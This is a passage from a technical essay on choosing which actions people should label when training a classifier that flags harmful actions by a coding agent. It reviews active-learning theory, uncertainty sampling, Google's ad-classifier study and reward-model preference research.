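When the labels are right, Hanneke's theorem cuts the leading term to 200 labels, but the additional term of a million is far larger. Whether the builder can avoid most of that million depends on the conditions that matter with perfect labels, above all whether harmful actions could be anywhere. When 1% of labels are wrong, selective questioning saves far more, reducing the total by a factor of about 67, but people would still have to make three million judgments. A mislabelling rate of 1% is ten times the base rate of harmful actions, so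 most actions labelled harmful would be harmless. Deliberately finding harmful actions and having several people check them is probably a better use of time than asking for more labels of this quality.

### What a computer can carry out

The bounds count labels and ignore computing time. A² as described has to calculate an error range for every remaining classifier, which is impossible for a linear layer with 4,096 weights. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni soon found a method that *Activized Learning* credits with setting a new standard of computational simplicity. As with CAL, the computer trains one classifier that blocks the new action and another that allows it. It asks a person to label the action only if the two fit the earlier labels about equally well, though neither has to fit them perfectly.

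*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) keeps no list of surviving classifiers and needs only an ordinary training program. The algorithm is more likely to request a label for an action when the choice between blocking and allowing it is close, and it gives more weight to labels it was unlikely to request. An unlucky early label therefore can't permanently stop the algorithm from requesting labels in part of the log, as it can with CAL. The weighted labels also give unbiased error estimates for other types of classifiers, so a builder who collected them for a linear layer could use them to assess an existing decision tree.

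Another approach is to compete with the best algorithm for the data at hand, instead of planning for the worst data. Suppose some algorithm, perhaps one nobody has found, could reach an error proportional to ν with m labels. A competitive algorithm is guaranteed to reach an error of that order with about m · ln N labels, where N is the number of classifiers. For a million classifiers, that is about 14 times as many, so 100 labels become about 1,400. Improving on this logarithmic factor in general is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing it would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. The error guarantee is also loose. If the algorithm reaches three times ν and ν is 0.05, the verifier is wrong on 15% of actions.

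Finding a linear classifier with an error of at most ν + ε can be computationally hard even when labels are plentiful. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* cites a proof of this for data with a bell-shaped distribution, even if the learner may ask about made-up actions. The paper gives a fast algorithm that guarantees only an error within a constant multiple of ν. It needs about 1/p or 1/ε questions, whichever is smaller, plus d times a power of log(1/ε), where p is the share of the rarer class.

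At the assumed base rate, 1/p is 1,000, so a builder who relies on questions alone should still expect to ask about 1,000 of them to find a harmful action. With perfect labels, a learner could avoid this by inventing extreme actions, far from anything in the log, until the rarer verdict appeared, as it eventually must. When some labels may be wrong, the learner can conclude little from the answers, because actions that extreme almost never occur, and even the best classifier could be wrong about all of them without noticeably increasing ν.

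## Asking about the actions the verifier is least sure of

The most common way to choose actions for people to judge is simpler than any of these algorithms. It is called uncertainty sampling, and it needs only a verifier that gives each action a score:

1. People judge a small first batch of actions, the seed set.
2. The builder trains a verifier on all the judgments so far.
3. The verifier scores every unlabelled action in the log.
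4. People judge the actions whose scores are closest to the decision boundary.
5. The builder returns to step 2, and stops when the budget runs out.

Raj and Bach's *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) describes three common measures of uncertainty. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely verdicts, so a small margin means the verifier is unsure. Least confidence is one minus the probability of the most likely verdict. Entropy is the sum of −p · log p over all verdicts, where p is the probability of each verdict, and it is highest when all verdicts are equally likely.

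With only two verdicts, all three measures put the actions in the same order. With three, such as safe, low-risk and high-risk, the orders can differ. Suppose the verifier gives one action probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another 40%, 30% and 30%. Margin sampling selects the first action because it has the smaller margin (0 against 0.1). The other two methods select the second because it has the higher entropy (1.57 bits against 1) and the lower top probability.

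Another approach is to train several models, called an ensemble, and ask people to judge the actions whose scores differ most between models. This separates two kinds of uncertainty. If five models all give an action a score of 0.5, the action is probably ambiguous, and one more label will change their scores little. If two models score it 0.1, one scores it 0.5 and two score it 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but a label will show which models are wrong.

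### A group of harmful actions that nobody gets to judge

CAL and A² treat an action as settled only when every classifier not yet ruled out agrees on it. Uncertainty sampling trains a single model and in effect treats an action as settled when that model is confident. The guarantees for CAL and A² don't cover uncertainty sampling, because a model can be confidently wrong about a kind of action missing from its training data.

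Suppose that 60 of the 100 harmful actions in a log of 100,000 are unauthorised database commands and 40 are unauthorised deletions of remote branches. The seed set comes from incident reports that involve only databases. After training, the verifier gives these scores:

| Kind of action | Actions | Harmful | Score | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database commands | 2,000 | 60 | 0.10 to 0.90 | at most 0.40 |
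| Unauthorised branch deletions | 40 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Everything else | 97,960 | 0 | below 0.02 | above 0.48 |

With a budget of 1,000 labels, people judge only database commands, and none of their answers trains the verifier to raise its score for branch deletions. The verifier may become perfect on databases, and so agree with every label collected, but its miss rate stays at 40%.

CAL would request a label for the first branch deletion it came to, because two classifiers that fit all the labels so far disagree about it. One blocks only the harmful database commands, and the other also blocks the branch deletions. Random labelling would have only a 33% chance of finding the branch deletions with 1,000 labels. An ensemble helps only if its members disagree about branch deletions, and models trained on the same database examples may all allow them.

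In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested what happens when a seed set leaves out known groups. They fine-tuned a small language model to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the comments in their training set. The seed set held 50 hateful comments, all directed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. Each method then chose 1,000 more comments over ten rounds. The second task was to find news articles about world affairs or sport, which made up 1% of the collection, and its seed set had no sports articles.

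The table gives averages over 25 runs. BALD is an ensemble-like method that runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Discriminative active learning trains a second model to tell labelled from unlabelled examples, then picks the unlabelled examples least like the labelled ones. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that belong to the class.

| Method | News: sports articles found | News: F1 | Hate speech: missing groups found | Hate speech: starting group found | Hate speech: F1 |
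|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 0.41 | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Least confidence | 90% | 0.73 | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| BALD | 87% | 0.68 | 9% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Discriminative active learning | 91% | 0.63 | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

On news, the missing group did no lasting harm, and uncertainty sampling was far better than random labelling. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the model could separate the news topics well, so a few sports articles were enough for it to learn the rest. On hate speech, precision stayed below 0.2 for every method, and the model's scores were a poor guide for finding the remaining cases. Judging whether a user authorised an action is probably more like the hate speech task.

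The missing groups explain only part of the failure. Least confidence also found only 10% of the comments directed at Muslims, and only 5% of all the hate speech when the seed set covered every religion. It selected about 27 comments directed at the missing groups, while 1,000 random labels would be expected to include about eight. The model therefore had more relevant examples than random labelling provides, but still learned less. One possible reason is that least confidence chose the harmless comments most similar to hate speech, which may have taught the model to flag almost nothing.

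Overall scores can hide these differences. On hate speech, discriminative active learning had an F1 only 0.03 higher than random labelling, but it found three times the share of the missing groups. The exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks, because the seed set was an extreme case and the test set had just 63 comments from all the missing groups combined.

### Why the result depends on the starting point

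*Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) explains why uncertainty sampling sometimes does better than training on all the data and sometimes much worse. The zero-one loss is the share of wrong verdicts. Ordinary training can't minimise this loss directly, because on a fixed set of examples it changes in jumps and gives no direction in which to improve. It is therefore replaced with a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes most.

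When actions are chosen at random for labelling, each new label moves the classifier, on average, towards a lower value of the substitute loss. Mussmann and Liang prove that when only actions near the boundary are labelled, each label instead moves the classifier, on average, towards a lower value of a slightly smoothed zero-one loss. A small shift of the boundary changes the verdict only on nearby actions, so their labels show whether the shift would remove more errors than it adds.

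Asking about the actions the verifier is least sure of can be an advantage, because the builder cares about the share of wrong verdicts. In the 1994 paper that introduced the method, classifiers trained on 999 chosen documents did better on 6 of 10 categories than classifiers trained on all 319,463 documents.

The disadvantage is that the zero-one loss can have several low points, and uncertainty sampling can settle in any of them. Mussmann and Liang built a data set of four clusters in which the classifier at each low point gets a different cluster wrong. Depending on which two examples were in the seed set, uncertainty sampling ended with an error of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Random labelling ended at about 20%. The verifier that misses branch deletions in the earlier example is at such a low point, since no small shift of its boundary would reach them.

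They also ran the method 2,860 times on 22 real data sets, with seed sets of 2 to 7,000 examples. On most of the data sets, its average final error was higher than random labelling's for most seed sizes. Larger seed sets lowered both the average error and its variation between runs.

Raj and Bach prove that a gentler version does reach a good classifier from any starting point. It takes actions as they arrive and asks about each one with probability

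1 / (1 + μ · |score|),

where the score is 0 at the boundary and μ sets how selective the method is. No action ever has a zero chance of selection. If some linear classifier gets every action right with room to spare, the expected error after n actions falls in proportion to 1/n. If not, an additional term proportional to the amount of noise remains.

The n in this result counts all the actions seen, including those nobody judged. Labelling every action gives the same 1/n rate, so any reduction in judgments depends on how many actions lie far from the boundary. Suppose the 98,000 actions outside the database group all have a score of −4. With μ = 1, people judge a fifth of them, which takes 163 hours and finds about eight of the 40 branch deletions. With μ = 100, they judge about 240 actions but have only a 10% chance of seeing any of the 40 deletions. The bound on the error also grows with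 the square of μ when μ is large.

### How the saving depends on the final error

When uncertainty sampling does find the right boundary, the number of labels it saves depends mainly on how many errors remain. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) compares uncertainty sampling with random labelling on 21 data sets, using logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Each method had 1,000 labels, and uncertainty sampling began with 100 random ones. The saving is the number of labels random labelling needs to reach a given error, divided by the number uncertainty sampling needs.

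Across the data sets, this factor had a correlation of 0.79 with one divided by the final error. Whenever the final error was below 10%, the factor was at least 3.

The reason is that a label teaches a logistic model most when the model was undecided. If the model gives an action a probability p of being harmful, the information in its label is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Uncertainty sampling collects labels worth 0.25 each. A random label is worth the average of p(1 − p), which is between half the error rate and the whole error rate if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Dividing one by the other gives a saving between

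1 / (4 × error) and 1 / (2 × error).

Hanneke's theorem gives a factor of the same form, 1/ν, for the leading term of the best possible algorithm.

| Final error | Saving for uncertainty sampling | 1/ν |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 2.5 to 5 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 to 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 25 to 50 | 100 |

Hanneke's factor holds for any data, but leaves out constants and the additional d/ε labels. Mussmann and Liang's range applies to the method people use, but only in the limit of many labels and only if the logistic model is accurate near the boundary. Their proof also uses a variant of that method that picks a fixed share of the actions at random.

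A builder shouldn't apply the formula to a raw log of a coding agent's actions. At the assumed base rate, a verifier that allows everything has an error of 0.1%, so the formula would imply a saving of 250 to 500 times. Mussmann and Liang left out data sets on which logistic regression was less than 1% better than always giving the more common answer. No verifier could be better by that much at a base rate of 0.1%, so their experiments provide no evidence about such a log. For a collection with many harmful actions and a final error of 10%, the formula suggests a saving of three to five times.

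### When features outnumber labels

Mussmann and Liang kept only data sets with fewer than 100 features, so that labels outnumbered features by at least ten to one. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, studied the case where features outnumber labels and proved that margin sampling can do worse than labelling examples chosen at random. This can happen even when every label is right, and even when the learner uses the true boundary to choose which examples to have labelled.

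A simplified example shows why. Suppose 1,000 features describe each action, but only one matters and the others vary at random by about one unit. A verifier trained on one harmful and one harmless action learns from the difference between them. On the 999 irrelevant features, the two actions are about 45 units apart by chance. If they are drawn at random, they might differ by 2 units on the feature that matters. If both lie right beside the boundary between harmful and harmless, they might differ by only 0.1, which is twenty times smaller, while the chance differences stay just as large. With many more labels than features, the chance differences average out, and labels near the boundary become the most useful.

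Țifrea and colleagues checked this on 15 data sets with more than 100 features each. They started from six random labels and collected at most a quarter as many labels as there were features. On most of the data sets, random labelling was more likely to beat margin sampling over a broad range of budgets. On 9 of the 15, margin sampling's largest gains over random labelling were typically smaller than its largest losses.

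Replacing some of the chosen actions with random ones didn't fix the problem, and neither did avoiding the actions closest to the model's own boundary. Margin sampling improved when the researchers removed the 25% or 50% of actions closest to the true boundary, but someone building a verifier doesn't know where that boundary is. The losses were smaller when one class was rarer, because margin sampling then collects more examples of that class.

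A linear layer trained on a few hundred labels, with a language model's 4,096-number representation as input, is well within the range where margin sampling may underperform. The risk is smaller if a few directions in the representation carry most of the information, as Checkervarty's results suggest.

### Results from larger comparisons

The algorithms with guarantees also work in practice, but they save fewer labels than the theory might suggest. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Huang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) compared five of them with passive learning on 22 data sets, using between 10 and 10,240 labels. It measured how much each algorithm reduced the error relative to passive learning with default settings, averaged over the different numbers of labels.

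With the best settings for each data set, the active algorithms reduced the error by 14.7% to 16.1%, and passive learning reduced it by 9.5%. With one setting for all the data sets, the reductions were 7.2% to 9.5% for the active algorithms and 7.2% for passive learning. A builder is closer to the second case, because finding the best settings for a new task takes labels they don't yet have. Results also varied widely with the order of the examples.

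Comparisons of uncertainty sampling with random labelling give conflicting results. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, cite three earlier surveys that ranked uncertainty-based methods first, though each recommended a different one. Other surveys found that no method consistently beat random labelling, and in one early study random labelling beat most methods in 89% of the experiments. Gonsior and colleagues ran more than 4.6 million combinations of data sets, methods, batch sizes and other settings to find out why the results differ. They conclude that studies with different settings agree only by chance, and that even how a method is implemented affects its results.

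For neural networks, choosing which examples to label usually matters less than what the network has already learned. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, trained image classifiers on three data sets, adding 500 labels at a time. Choosing the images improved accuracy by only 1% to 4% over random labelling. Pretraining the network and adding altered copies of the labelled images improved it by up to 60%. Uncertainty sampling still brought a small but statistically significant gain when added to both. Methods that aim only for variety did not consistently bring such a gain.

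The savings can be larger. In *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026), a neural network learned to predict a numerical property of materials that control light. It needed an average of 935 chosen examples to match the accuracy it reached with 2,500 random ones, a factor of 2.7. However, that task had no rare class to overlook.

### Google's classifiers for unsafe advertisements

The most striking reported reduction in training data comes from a task that resembles an action verifier's. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google trained language models to recognise advertisements that break its policies, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the advertisements in ordinary traffic are clickbait.

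A language model first labels a large collection of advertisements as clickbait or harmless, using a written description of the policy. The program then groups similar advertisements within each label and finds where clickbait groups overlap with harmless ones. It sends experts pairs of very similar advertisements with opposite labels from each overlap. If there are too many pairs, it prioritises those that cover more of the collection. The method combines uncertainty sampling, since it looks for cases near the boundary between the two labels, with a way of ensuring variety.

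The researchers randomly split the experts' labels into a training set and a test set. They fine-tune the model, then repeat the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

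A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people each call 40% of advertisements clickbait, they would agree on 52% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.79.

The comparison covered two sizes of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and two tasks. The baseline models trained on about 100,000 crowd-worker labels, and the others on about 400 expert-labelled advertisements for the easier task and 250 for the harder one.

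| Model and task | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with chosen expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model's accuracy barely improved, though it did just as well with far fewer labels. The larger model improved by 55% to 65%, but stayed well below the experts' agreement with one another, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

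These results don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the examples, because two other things changed at the same time. The expert labels were much better, since the crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41. Also, about 40% of the expert-labelled advertisements broke the policy, compared with 5% of the crowd-labelled ones. Separating these effects would take a third group of models, trained on a few hundred expert labels for randomly chosen advertisements with the same share of violations. Krause and Chang say that the gains require high-quality labels, and that these reliably beat crowd labels only when kappa between labellers is above 0.8.

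The number of training examples also understates the work, because pairs of experts rated them and the test sets needed another 250 advertisements for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. If two experts judged every advertisement, they made about 1,300 judgments for the easier task and 800 for the harder one. At 30 seconds each, these would take 11 and 7 hours, compared with 833 hours for 100,000 crowd labels. The experiments therefore cut the number of judgments by a factor of roughly 75 to 125, which is still a large saving. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

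The chosen advertisements also served as the test set, so the kappa values measure agreement on difficult cases rather than on ordinary traffic. Experts would never have seen an advertisement that the first model confidently labeled harmless and that resembled nothing it labeled clickbait.

### Rules for choosing actions

The seed set should be broad. Mussmann and Liang's results favour a large random one, but harm is so rare that only the harmless examples can come from a random draw. The harmful examples have to be searched for, and finding five of each of 20 kinds would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

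**Part of every round should go to random picks.** If 200 of 1,000 labels go to actions drawn at random from the whole log, the chance of including at least one of the 40 missed branch deletions is 8%. If a simple rule can pick out the 5,000 actions that delete, overwrite or publish something, including those 40, drawing the 200 from that group raises the chance to 80%. A few picks should still come from the rest of the log, in case some harmful actions fall outside the rule.

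With a linear classifier, it is cautious to wait until labels outnumber features before switching to this method, which for 4,096 features means 34 hours of judging. A quicker option is to test the method by training two copies of the verifier on the same seed set, adding 200 chosen labels to one and 200 random labels from the same pool to the other, and comparing them on separate test examples. The builder can then continue with the better method and train on all 400 labels. One comparison may mislead, so it is worth repeating with other seed sets. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that results for random labelling alone have differed by as much as 13% between studies with the same data and settings. It also warns against setting the decision threshold on chosen examples, because they are not typical of the actions the verifier will see.

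**Watch for signs of failure.** The test results should show the miss rate for each kind of harm separately.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A random pick is harmful, but the verifier scored it near zero | The seed set left out a kind of harm | Search for similar actions and add them |
| Verifiers with different seed sets miss different kinds of harm | Each has settled on a different boundary | Combine the seed sets and start again |
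| Chosen labels help no more than random ones | Too few labels for the number of features, or a high final error | Return to random labelling or use fewer features |
| People disagree about many of the chosen actions | The boundary runs through ambiguous cases | Clarify the rules or let the verifier abstain |

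## Evidence from the training of reward models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human judgments. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and said which looked better. A reward model learned to predict their answers, and its scores guided the agent's training. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

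They also tried to pick the pairs of clips that would teach the reward model most, by training an ensemble of reward models and asking about the pairs on which its members' predictions varied most. To test whether this helped, they repeated the training with random pairs, using simulated answers. Selection helped on some tasks but did worse than random choice on others.

Companies have since collected hundreds of thousands of such comparisons to train language models, and many researchers have tried to reduce the number needed. Their work is the closest large body of evidence for anyone building a verifier. Reward models and verifiers both usually start from a pretrained language model and learn from slow, expensive human judgments of an AI system's output. But a reward model learns from choices between two answers, which affects how far careful selection of examples can reduce the number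 of judgments needed.

### How a reward model learns from choices

Most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

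When a reward model is trained on comparisons, only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the training loss unchanged. The model can therefore rank two commands without indicating whether either is acceptable. If one command deletes five shared branches and the other deletes 50, people will prefer the first, but a verifier may have to block both. Setting the score below which the verifier blocks an action requires human yes-or-no judgments on single actions.

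Comparisons also have no rare class. One answer always wins, and swapping the order of the two turns a win into a loss, so the labels are balanced however the researchers collect them. Every comparison in a random sample of a thousand is of some use, whereas a thousand random actions by the coding agent contain about one harmful action. A selection method that does no better than choosing comparisons at random might therefore still do much better than choosing actions at random.

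The measures differ too. Researchers usually report how often people or models prefer the trained model's answers, or how many choices the reward model predicts correctly. If a reward model badly misjudged one answer in 1,000, either measure would barely change. None of the studies of comparisons described here measured a miss rate for rare harm.

Learning theory suggests that savings on comparisons will be small. If people pick the better of two typical answers 73% of the time, even a perfect reward model mispredicts 27% of their choices. With a best-in-class error of 0.27, the factor in Hanneke's theorem is below 4, and Mussmann and Liang's formula for uncertainty sampling gives a saving of 0.9 to 1.9 times. A much larger reported saving therefore probably has another source as well.

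### What makes a comparison informative

A comparison teaches little if its result is obvious. As Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, put it, a chess game between a world champion and a beginner says little about how good either is. A comparison also teaches little if it repeats what earlier ones have covered. Their method weighs both considerations with a quantity from classical statistics, the Fisher information. For a reward model whose last layer is linear, it is

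information = sum over all comparisons of p(1 − p) · x xᵀ,

where p is the probability that the first answer wins and x is the list of differences between the two answers' features. The result is a table of numbers (a matrix), and the method picks the batch of comparisons that gives it the largest determinant. Statisticians call this a D-optimal design.

Suppose answers have just two features, length and politeness. Two comparisons between answers that differ only in length give a determinant of 0, because they provide no information about politeness. If one pair differs by one unit of length and the other by one unit of politeness, and both answers in each pair are equally likely to win, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. If one answer in the second pair instead has a 99% chance of winning, the determinant falls to 0.0025.

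Shen and colleagues tested the method on answers from three language models, using labels from existing reward models. The method ranked answers better than the other selection rules they tried, and its results varied less between runs. Retraining after every 125 labels worked better than waiting for 1,000. Shen and colleagues do not report how many labels the method saved.

The same formula works for a verifier if x holds the features of a single action and p is its probability of being harmful. The term p(1 − p) matters much more in this case. For a pair of answers where one has a 73% chance of being preferred, the term is 0.20, so replacing that pair with a toss-up increases it by only about a quarter. For an action with a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the term is 0.001, and a toss-up's is 250 times as large. Selecting which items to label could therefore save far more judgments on a coding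 agent's log than on comparisons, provided that the verifier's probabilities are roughly right. Harmful actions that the verifier confidently scores as harmless would still get almost no weight.

The D-optimal method tries to reduce uncertainty about the reward model as a whole. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes questions on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the estimated lead of one answer over another is 2 points, give or take 1.5. The estimate is imprecise, but the first answer is almost certainly better. A second pair, with a lead of 0.2 give or take 0.5, has a more precise estimate and an unknown winner. Their rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

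margin of error − size of the estimated lead,

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They calculate the saving for a simple case with d unrelated pairs. The better answer leads by a full point in all but one pair, where it leads by a small gap g. A method that spreads labels evenly must collect as many for every pair as the hardest one requires, on the order of d/g² in total. Their rule stops collecting labels for the clear pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/g². With 50 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 150 labels instead of 5,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

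Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee for any finite set of pairs without exact ties, as long as some linear reward model gives the true probabilities. The bound depends on how close the actual pairs are to ties, whereas earlier bounds assumed the worst case. If no pair's favourite has more than a 95% chance of winning, the bound's leading term is within about a factor of three of the best possible, again apart from constants and logarithms.

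In the simple case, two thirds of the 150 labels go to a single pair on which people split 52.5 to 47.5. A reward model that has to rank every pair correctly needs those labels, but a verifier can abstain when people are so evenly split.

The simpler rule also worked on real human choices. Zhao and Jun trained a linear layer on a small language model's representations, using existing human choices from Anthropic's collection on helpfulness and harmlessness. Averaged over 50 runs, the layer predicted held-out choices better when their rule selected the training data than when random selection or any of four other methods did. The D-optimal method did well at first and then fell behind, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The differences between methods were less certain when the resulting reward models picked the best of eight answers.

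### A tenfold saving from two changes

The largest reduction in the number of choices needed comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tuned Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, on fewer than 20,000 choices between pairs of answers and matched what the standard method achieved with 200,000. The choices came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, it calculated the Bradley–Terry probability that each answer would be preferred, then drew the winner at random according to those probabilities.

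In the standard method, the original language model writes all the answers, and a reward model learns from all the choices before the language model starts to improve. Asghari and colleagues instead train online, updating both models after every 64 choices, so later comparisons involve answers from an improved model. They also select which pairs to compare. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict the winner of every pair. The simulator then judges the pair on which those predictions vary most.

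One of the prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the first two would show at most a preference in wording.

The tenfold figure combines the effects of online learning and of selecting the pairs. Asghari and colleagues also ran the online method with random pairs, and it did much better than the standard method. Selecting the pairs improved it further, but they show the difference only in a graph. They cite earlier studies in which selecting comparisons cut the data needed by a factor of two to five. If selection contributed that much here, online learning would account for the remaining factor of two to five. This is only a rough guess, since the earlier studies used different models and a narrower range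 of prompts.

Online learning helps mainly because the language model improves and the reward model keeps learning from its latest answers. Someone building a verifier may not be training the agent, so they can count on only part of this benefit. The closest equivalent is to collect labels on the current agent's actions rather than on those in an old log.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels. They fitted the curve

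win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^−b

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants, and extended both curves. The standard method's curve then has to hold up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 training prompts provide. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the old one. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving would be about 230. The tenfold saving is an experimental result, but the thousandfold one is an extrapolation that depends heavily on a small difference between two curves.

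### Tuning a model and training a reward model

The same set of comparisons can be excellent for tuning a language model and poor for training a reward model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers to about 60,000 prompts from 30 language models of very different sizes. They tried nine ways of picking two answers per prompt and had a large language model judge each pair. They used the resulting comparisons both to train reward models and to tune a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

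With two new selection rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons tuned a model better than 60,000 random ones, a 6- to 12-fold reduction. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full collection without active selection, only a 1.5-fold reduction.

The table shows four of the nine methods, each with the full set of prompts. The scores are improvements over the starting model. The tuned model is scored on its average across four general benchmarks, and the reward model is scored on the RewardBench 2 test. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column of scores and below 0.02 in the second as noise.

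| How the pair was chosen | Tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Pair with the most uncertain result | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large model's answer over a tiny model's, with no judging | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The best method for tuning used no judgments. It relied on the assumption that a model with 32 billion parameters had written a better answer than one with 0.6 billion, so the large saving in tuning is weak evidence about the value of a well-chosen judgment. For the reward model, this shortcut was by far the worst method, and choosing pairs at random was nearly as good as choosing the most uncertain ones. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that a reward model benefits more from variety than from large gaps in quality. A verifier also has to assess whatever an agent produces,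 so the 1.5-fold saving is more relevant.

Melikidze and colleagues' best rule favors pairs with a clear difference in quality, while Zhao and Jun ask about close pairs because they have a different goal. Zhao and Jun want to pick the right winner in every pair, including near ties. Melikidze and colleagues want a model that does well on general benchmarks, and clear examples of good against bad provide less noisy training data for that. A verifier needs clear examples to learn what harm looks like, but it also needs close ones to learn where harm begins.

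### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared selecting answer pairs for judgment with choosing them at random, and found neither consistently better. The researchers tuned four language models with up to seven billion parameters, using an online form of DPO in which each model is trained on its own latest answers. Their selection method first picks the prompts on which the model is least sure what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated reward. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. Selection took about 20 times as much computing time per cycle as random choice.

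The extra computing time matters less when people supply the labels. A few more minutes of computing would be worthwhile if they saved even 5% of the eight hours that 1,000 judgments take, and a verifier that already scores every action has done most of the computing. The more serious problem is that Oh and colleagues found no reliable saving.

Selection prevented some failures. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, random choice lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with another, because some runs collapsed during training on the judge's feedback. With selection, accuracy hardly changed. Stronger starting models rarely collapsed under either method.

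Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, return to the kind of task that Christiano and colleagues used. Their reward models learned from 60 comparisons between short recordings of simulated robots, on 12 tasks. They tried five ways of estimating how unsure a reward model is, and picked the comparison whose answer would be expected to reveal most about the model. This expected information gain is

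uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions.

In the earlier example, two ensembles of five models each give an action an average score of 0.5. In the first, all five models score the action 0.5, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. In the second, the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The first term is still 1 bit but the second is 0.58 bits, so the gain is 0.42 bits.

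With simulated labels, roughly 5% to 15% of which were wrong, selection significantly beat random choice for three of the five methods. With labels from crowd workers, it didn't beat random choice for any of them. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a single set of scores can't represent.

The next table compares the studies. "Same training" means that the baseline differed only in how it picked the pairs.

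| Study | Source of the labels | Baseline | Saving | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulator | Random pairs, same training | None consistent | Scores on robot tasks and Atari games |
| Shen and colleagues | Existing reward models | Other selection rules, same training | Better results, no factor given | Ranking of answers, quality of the best of 500 |
| Zhao and Jun | People | Random pairs and four other rules, same training | Better results, no factor given | Held-out human choices |
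| Asghari and colleagues | Simulator | Standard method, not online | More than 10 times, including online learning | Win rate according to the same simulator |
| Melikidze and colleagues, tuning | Language model | Random pairs, same training | 6 to 12 times | Four general benchmarks |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | Language model | Full collection without active selection | 1.5 times | RewardBench 2 |
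| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and language models | Random pairs, same training | None consistent | Win rate and general benchmarks |
| Zhou and Biyik, simulated labels | Simulator | Random pairs, same training | Faster learning for three of five methods | Held-out simulated choices |
| Zhou and Biyik, crowd labels | People | Random pairs, same training | None | Held-out human choices |

### Why the results differ

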